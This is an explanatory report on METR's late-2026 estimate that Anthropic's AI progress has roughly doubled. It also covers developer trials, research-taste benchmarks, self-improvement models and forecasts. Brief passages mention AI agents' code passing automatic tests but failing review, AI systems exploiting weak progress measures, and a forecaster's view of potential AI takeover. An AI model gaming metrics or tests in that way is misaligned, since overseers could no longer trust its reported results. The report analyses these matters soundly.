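METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

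The central measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company never released. METR dated those models from the day they became available to most employees. It then compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
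| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings almost two years' worth of the earlier progress. The 95% interval makes this look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumed relative difficulty of the tasks, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Because the index's scale is arbitrary, the recent gains shrink if the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the main analysis assumes.

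METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look like acceleration. Saturated benchmarks could hide some of the recent progress, which would make the estimate too low.

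Progress at Anthropic has still most likely sped up somewhat. Epoch AI's public scores for the company's best models give a similar ratio, about 1.7. An earlier version of Anthropic's own estimate was also about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). A single jump in spring 2026 could explain the public models' scores, but the later unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

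METR's conclusion is narrower than the headlines. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim concerns well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, and METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to messier work. Most members of the team, but not all, endorsed the factor of two.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

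METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The remaining explanations are AI assistance, extra staff, and improvements in method that would have happened anyway. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed. If progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9 and AI's share of it is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If the true acceleration is only 1.4 times, the same share gives about 1.3 times.

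AI may have this effect by letting researchers test more ideas. One researcher told METR in an interview that some experiments never happened in the past because coding up a single idea could take two days, and that people now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and METR calls its own figure substantially uncertain. AI was mostly helping people do research rather than doing it alone. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

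The strongest challenge to the 80% figure concerns a different use of compute. Training compute goes into the models that a company builds, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of research with two inputs:

rate of progress from better methods ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour has to become 3.5 times as productive to double the rate on its own, because 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. If experiment compute also doubles, labour productivity only has to double. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. A rough calculation gives a similar result. When both inputs grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the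 gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

This argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, so records of its experiment compute could confirm or refute it. Even if Tadepalli is right, AI would still be part of the cause, since the extra compute was worth buying only because AI had made the researchers more productive. But the speed-up would depend on a continued supply of chips, and a limit on research compute would reduce it.

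Progress may also have become easier for reasons unrelated to the amount of work done. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, which produced large gains for the effort involved. This fits the idea that each company gets a boost when it masters the method. Such a boost explains the faster pace in late 2025 better than in October 2026, when by METR's account it had lasted a year.

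### What Anthropic's redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster.

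The redactions do the most damage to the evidence on what is causing the acceleration. Readers can see the index-based estimates and their ranges, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that finding either.

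The hidden evidence may not be decisive. METR writes that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. McCandlish also accepted the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

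Public and private accounts of the speedup can differ. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, which it called more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

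METR disclosed several weaknesses in the process too. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement much more than they would with an ordinary scientific paper, although none of this shows that the estimate is wrong.

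### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial avoids the problem of competing causes. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. Because the developers could not save the easier tasks for AI, any average difference in working time could be attributed to the tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI made the developers about 20% slower. The developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

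That slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the mistaken belief matters for every later study that relies on people's impressions. METR also gave a small set of the same tasks to an AI agent working alone. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review (METR, 2025), which suggests that such tests can overstate how usable AI-written code is.

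METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026 Becker and colleagues considered its data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and some withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long any one task had taken.

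The missing people and tasks were probably those with the most to gain from AI, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but it doesn't give a reliable figure. METR (2026) has also tried to estimate time savings from transcripts of people's sessions with a coding agent. This method doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but the researcher has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it, which a trial measures.

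A newer design compares one AI model with another. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script (fine-tuning gives a trained model further training for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

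Nobody had to work without AI, so the refusals that spoiled the earlier trial were less likely to be a problem. The result is strong for such a short gap between models, but it comes from a pilot on one task with an unusually clear measure of success. It also doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Writing code faster helps less if people still have to decide what to try. Researchers call the skill of making those decisions "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this skill, the ability to design experiments on a given problem and learn from the results.

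Jaffe and Sherburn built eight open-ended tasks that resemble work at a leading AI company. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the model decides what to do next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so a model can't score higher by being better at programming. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip, or 120 hours in total. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

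A model that reaches the expert's result with half the experimental compute scores a multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about one-thirtieth as much per run as the experts. Among the best models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

But Jaffe and Sherburn find no acceleration in the same data when they look at final results instead of compute. Performance has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both findings can be true if extra experiments bring smaller and smaller gains. Suppose an expert scores 78 halfway through the budget and 80 at the end. A model that reaches 80 at the halfway point gets a multiplier of two, although it was only two points ahead. The multiplier is the better guide for a company short of compute, but a rapid rise in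 it doesn't mean that discoveries are improving as rapidly.

Models do less well at judging which problems or approaches are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and a human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on the concrete approaches.

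Both benchmarks score models on how well they agree with people, so a model with better ideas than the researchers could score badly. Still, the results are consistent with METR's description of Anthropic, in which AI mostly helps carry out research that people direct.

### Why a twelvefold gain for staff is not twelvefold progress

In October 2026, Anthropic staff reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The figure is an average from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

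Such impressions can be very wrong, as they were for the developers in the 2025 trial. A few very high answers can also pull up an average. In an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users, which the forum writer wunan discusses, the median reported gain was 2x but the mean was over 3x.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had criticised another of the company's staff surveys, which Anthropic used to help argue that its models were *not* close to automating research. METR said that the survey was too small, that its framing was poor and its answer options too coarse, and that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. METR's criticism applies equally to surveys that suggest an enormous gain.

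Even an accurate report would describe only the work that AI speeds up. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other things, and coding becomes 12 times faster. The same work then takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of a day, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast overall. The gain can be larger if the researcher spends the time saved on something useful, but thinking, meetings and waiting for experiments still take time.

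Counts of code have the same limitation. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what that might mean for research, using a standard formula from economics:

research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

If a researcher who used to spend half their time coding (a = 0.5) produces 8 times as much code, with no change in their other work, their output rises by a factor of √8 ≈ 2.8. This estimate hardly changed when Kwa varied how easily code could substitute for other work. If the two are poor substitutes, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding became extremely fast, which frees time for everything else. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding.

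The result is more sensitive to the value of the extra code. AI can use more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that, after adjusting for this, about half of the remaining code might have very little value. The table applies Kwa's formula to these cases. Its last column uses the same exponent for labour as Tadepalli's model and holds experiment compute constant.

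| Assumption about the extra code | Increase in useful code | Researcher's output | Overall research progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is as good as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| It is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| It is 1.5 times as wordy, and half the rest is worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa's own best guess is that coding agents alone multiply the researcher's output by about 2.5, though other METR staff disagree with the method. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argued that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because so much of the extra code would be of low value.

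None of this proves that the twelvefold figure is false. With the same exponent, making research labour 12 times as productive would make progress from better methods only about 4 times as fast. Cotra works backwards from METR's conclusion to the labour productivity it would require. Progress also comes from training compute, so doubling the overall pace might require methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because the easier ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

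That is close to what Anthropic's staff report, but it only weakly confirms their reports. The calculation assumes that METR's factor of two is right and that AI caused most of it. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, or if Anthropic also bought much more compute for experiments, a far smaller labour gain would explain the speedup. Cotra's forecast of how such gains might compound relies on the same assumptions.

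### What trials and access studies can establish

Trials provide the clearest causal evidence, but only for work that fits into an experiment. A trial in which people spend eight hours speeding up a script leaves out the weeks of waiting for a training run, the choice between rival projects, and the chance that a colleague on another team has already solved the problem. A 1.8-fold gain on one task could lead to a much smaller gain for the company if that task wasn't limiting its progress, or a larger one if AI makes it practical to pursue whole lines of research that people used to skip.

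METR's access to Anthropic let it examine the whole process, including those delays. But METR had no otherwise identical company whose staff worked without AI, so it had to compare Anthropic with its own past, when it had fewer people, less compute and different methods. Other AI companies are poor comparisons because they also use AI in their research. Better records from Anthropic would narrow the uncertainty about the rate of progress, but wouldn't fully make up for the lack of a comparison company.

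An AI company could combine the two designs by giving a new internal model to some randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. The teams would share ideas, which would blur the comparison, and a few weeks may be too short for any improvement in the research to show. But the company would have a controlled test of AI's effect on its own real research projects, which neither METR's trials nor its assessment of Anthropic provides.

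In a less demanding proposal, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out public measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that METR would no longer be the only outside judge of evidence the public can't see. The compute figures could also be used to test Tadepalli's explanation, provided Anthropic reports compute for experiments separately from compute for training finished models.

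## Models of whether progress can feed on itself

AI already speeds up AI research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speedup to AI. A single doubling would make dangerous systems arrive sooner, but the pace would then hold steady. The more alarming possibility is a loop in which better AI speeds up research, faster research produces better AI, and each round takes less time than the last. Economists have a simple model of when this happens, but its inputs are so uncertain that the loop could be strong enough to sustain itself or fall well short.

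### The basic model

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do. If S doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Software improves at this proportional rate:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

R is the amount of research and c is a constant. λ (lambda) describes how much extra research helps. If λ = 1, doubling the research doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is lower, the gain is smaller because some researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, the same amount of research produces half the growth rate each time S doubles.

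While people do the research, R rises only as fast as companies hire them. Once AI does it, R rises with S, because better software means more AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with S gives:

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces this approach to the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which ideas get steadily harder to find and progress continues only if the number of researchers keeps growing. AI could make that number grow much faster.

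Tadepalli's model adds experiment compute, giving labour a share α (alpha) and compute the rest, so R = labour^α × compute^(1 − α). If the stock of chips is fixed, only labour grows, and R rises in proportion to S^α. Growth then speeds up only if αλ is greater than β, which is harder to achieve because α is less than 1.

The table shows how much this matters when β = 1 and the first doubling takes six months. With αλ = 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2 = 1.15, so the next one takes 13% less time. With αλ = 0.75, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last.

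| Improvement in software | Time if αλ = 1.2 | Time if αλ = 1 | Time if αλ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 32 times | 23 months | 30 months | 44 months |
| 1,024 times | 35 months | 5 years | 12 years |
| about a million times | 43 months | 10 years | 82 years |

After a year, the three cases are still only about two months apart.

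### Where the explosion would stop

In the fastest case, the doubling times, 6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + …, never add up to more than 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. Mathematically, software becomes infinitely good by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and physical limits would end the process much earlier. Even the best possible software can get only limited performance from a chip, and AI systems may run out of data about parts of the world that nobody has recorded.

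Progress is also limited by the time needed to go once round the loop, which Ord calls the "generation time". He shows that software can't become infinitely good in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. In the table's fastest case the twentieth doubling takes 13 days, but a pretraining run alone now takes weeks or months. AI could shorten those runs, but probably not without limit. Some improvements take far longer, such as a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, which Ord expects to take decades.

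Growth can accelerate dramatically without heading for infinity. Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up while AI takes over the research, continue at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates from simulations that, with compute held constant, progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as in the recent past and might be more than 10 times as fast, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

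The model also ignores the difference between efficiency and capability because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out, models of this kind measure research in units of efficiency. A million copies of a researcher with poor judgement may never find what one brilliant researcher would. Ord agrees that the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, but regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

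### How strong the loop is now

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but we can roughly estimate their ratio from history. If software has improved at a steady rate while research kept growing, the extra research must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research. In a 2025 study for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put the ratio above 1. They concluded that the loop was probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

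Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the ratio exactly 1. Their loop runs through capability, measured by ECI, instead of the number of AI researchers. It sustains itself if this product is greater than 1:

(λ/β) × (proportional gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5

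The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data on compute and capability, and means that a tenfold improvement in software efficiency adds about 15 points to a model's ECI score. With λ/β = 1, each ECI point has to make research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). From the gains that engineers report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think this gain has been rising. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6, so the loop adds to progress but can't keep accelerating it unless something else grows too.

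That conclusion depends heavily on how fast software improves, which is disputed. The next table shows the results of their formula for several of the estimates they collected, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | λ/β | Gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

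If software improves tenfold a year, 9% is more than enough. The tenfold figure covers all of training, while some of the lower estimates cover only pretraining, so the table doesn't show which is right.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, λ/β is lower and the loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues couldn't adjust for this because they found no public figures for how much of any company's research budget goes on running AI models.

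Even people who start from the same model disagree about how much stronger the loop would have to be to sustain itself. On the 9% estimate, it would have to become 1.7 times as strong. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites the same model but argues that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong. Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

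### Whether research would run short of compute

The basic model lets labour make up for any shortage of compute, if there is enough of it. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as much labour makes research 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 1,000 times as fast. Real research may be less forgiving, because an idea that nobody can test is worth little. Economists allow for this with a more general formula, here with labour and compute given equal weight:

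research speed = (0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the basic model. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, research speed has a ceiling that no amount of labour can break. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with ρ = −0.2, for which the ceiling is about 32 times the original speed. A hundred times as much labour then makes research only 6 times as fast. With ρ = −1, the ceiling is just 2 times.

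Attempts to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research have been inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated this using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, labour replaces compute easily. Their alternative model accounts for the growing size of experiments on the newest AI models, which means the same chips can run fewer of them. Under that model, labour can hardly replace compute at all. The result depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which could not be determined from the data.

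Epoch AI describes a related problem, which is that some software improvements may work only, or mainly, on very large models. Researchers could then exhaust the methods that work at one scale and have to wait for more training compute to go further. Epoch AI calls this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and adds that automated researchers might find ways around the problem. It also thinks some earlier studies underestimated past software progress, and correcting for that makes an explosion more likely. It isn't clear which of the two effects is larger.

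METR's findings rule out only the most pessimistic view of compute, in which a shortage of it makes extra labour worthless. Davidson, who works at Forethought, argues that extra labour must have some value if Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. But that doubling is compatible with a ceiling on the pace of progress at several times today's, which Davidson considers more plausible. If Anthropic also greatly increased its compute for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, the evidence against a low ceiling is even weaker.

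AI may also improve only some parts of model training, just as it speeds up only part of a researcher's day. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back. A year of acceleration could be one of these spurts, even if AI caused all of it.

The assumption of fixed compute may be too pessimistic over several years, because better AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips. This reinvestment makes the feedback loop stronger but also slower, since chips, data centres and power supplies take time to build.

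### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra used a version of this model in November 2026 to estimate that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive. Training compute did not start growing faster, so the whole increase in pace had to come from software. If software supplied half of the earlier growth, it must now improve 3 times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If it supplied two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. When labour and experiment compute matter equally, the required labour gain is the square of this software speed-up. Cotra then adds an allowance for easy ideas running out.

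Cotra compares a tenfold gain here to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from each researcher leading a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. If AI has made progress only 1.3 times as fast, the labour gain before that allowance is between 2 and 3 times, and if it has made progress 1.7 times as fast, the gain is between 4 and 6 times. If Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as its earlier trend implied, all these gains would halve.

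In spring 2026, Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* an outside estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, enough to make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. A rise from 1.6 to 10 in roughly half a year would be astonishing. Some of it may be real, but its size is also a reason to suspect that the 1.6 was too low or the 10 too high.

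Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A large gain in labour isn't enough for that; the loop must also be strong enough to sustain itself. Anthropic's best public ECI scores, which have been rising by about 22 points a year, allow a rough test. If the tenfold gain built up over a year, each point added about 11% to labour productivity. If productivity had already doubled by spring and most of the gain came in the last six months, each point added about 16%.

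The second figure just reaches the 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. But it covers only labour, and if experiment compute accounts for half of research effort, total effort rose by only about 8% per point. That is too little if software efficiency triples each year, and just about enough if it rises tenfold. So even if Cotra is right about the size of the labour gain, the faster loop might not follow.

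Davidson is similarly moderate, and now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than before but "could still go either way". METR's report made Davidson much more confident that better models provide more research labour, but only slightly more confident that this labour can get around a shortage of compute. Even without an intelligence explosion, automating AI research would make progress much faster than it is now.

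### Whether AI research suits AI

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues from AI's progress in mathematics. AI struggled with school competitions in 2024, but in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. It did so without showing much ability to ask important new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model. An AI system that keeps combining known ideas and testing the results could therefore achieve a great deal.

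One critic replied that most of the work is defining a good measure of progress, since AI systems learn to exploit bad ones. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answered that researchers already have useful measures, such as pretraining loss or how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also described a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026 in which better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without subject expertise.

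Patel's case is strongest for pretraining, where a computer can score each attempt, and weaker for AI research as a whole. OpenAI's o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, so an automated researcher that only lowered loss could miss much of what makes a model useful. Current models are also much worse than experienced researchers at judging which projects are worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues allow for an explosion limited to "narrow" abilities, in which AI becomes very good at improving its own training but advances much more slowly at work whose quality is hard to check.

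Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical about the loop itself. In a conversation with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil said the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that AI could make about ten years of progress in six months with fixed compute and roughly fixed data. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50%.

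### When AI research might be automated

Forecasts became sharply earlier after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

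| Forecaster, November 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
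| Erdil, speaking to Patel | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he defended the new date again on 24 November. Paul Christiano moved further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Erdil's two figures are consistent because he thinks a rapid explosion is possible but otherwise expects a long wait. "Full automation" may also cover much more than AI research.

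The AI Futures Project used several methods, and most of them pointed to 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave the second half of 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs gave late 2027. (Anthropic says Claude led more than 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February.) Extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report gave mid-2028.

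These methods agree partly because they share evidence. Nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in either would move several of the dates together. The group's more detailed model gave the earliest median, February 2027, but only after the forecasters kept just the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. A model that assigned such a low probability to present conditions may also forecast the next few months poorly, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why it had gone wrong.

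The group's earlier record is another reason to allow for delay. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI progress from 2025 until the arrival of superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The forecast was too fast, but impressive given how aggressive it was. By METR's figures, however, the AI-driven part of the speed-up is now five months ahead of the scenario.

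Automation of AI research in 2027 is therefore a serious possibility, though the evidence for that year is thin. A self-sustaining loop is even less certain, because it also depends on compute and on how quickly ideas run out. Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast different dates, but they agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that even a 20% chance of such an explosion before 2029 calls for a plan that nobody yet has.

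## AI spending, AI revenue and what could stop the investment

Forecasts of automated AI research assume that somebody will keep paying for chips. So far, better models have earned more revenue, and that revenue and the prospect of more have persuaded investors to fund the compute for still better models. In late 2026 this cycle was continuing, but three of the four biggest buyers of AI hardware were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. A crash is a real possibility, and on rough estimates it would cut the pace of AI progress by about half.

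### From better models to revenue and capital

Anthropic offers the clearest view, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the figures from its filing:

| Three months to | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous three months |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
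| March 2026 | $4.7 billion | |
| June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

The last figure is a sharp slowdown, but revenue that grew by 47% every three months would still be 4.7 times as large after a year (1.47⁴). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute ordered years ahead, and to a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations.

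Todd considers revenue the hardest benchmark to game, because customers have to pay. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026.

Better test scores don't guarantee more revenue, though. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), but then stalled. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). (Annualised revenue is revenue from a short period scaled up to a year. OpenAI won't explain exactly how it calculates this.) Insiders put much of the blame on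 the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which early testers complained was hard to work with, even though its Astra version had roughly tied the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

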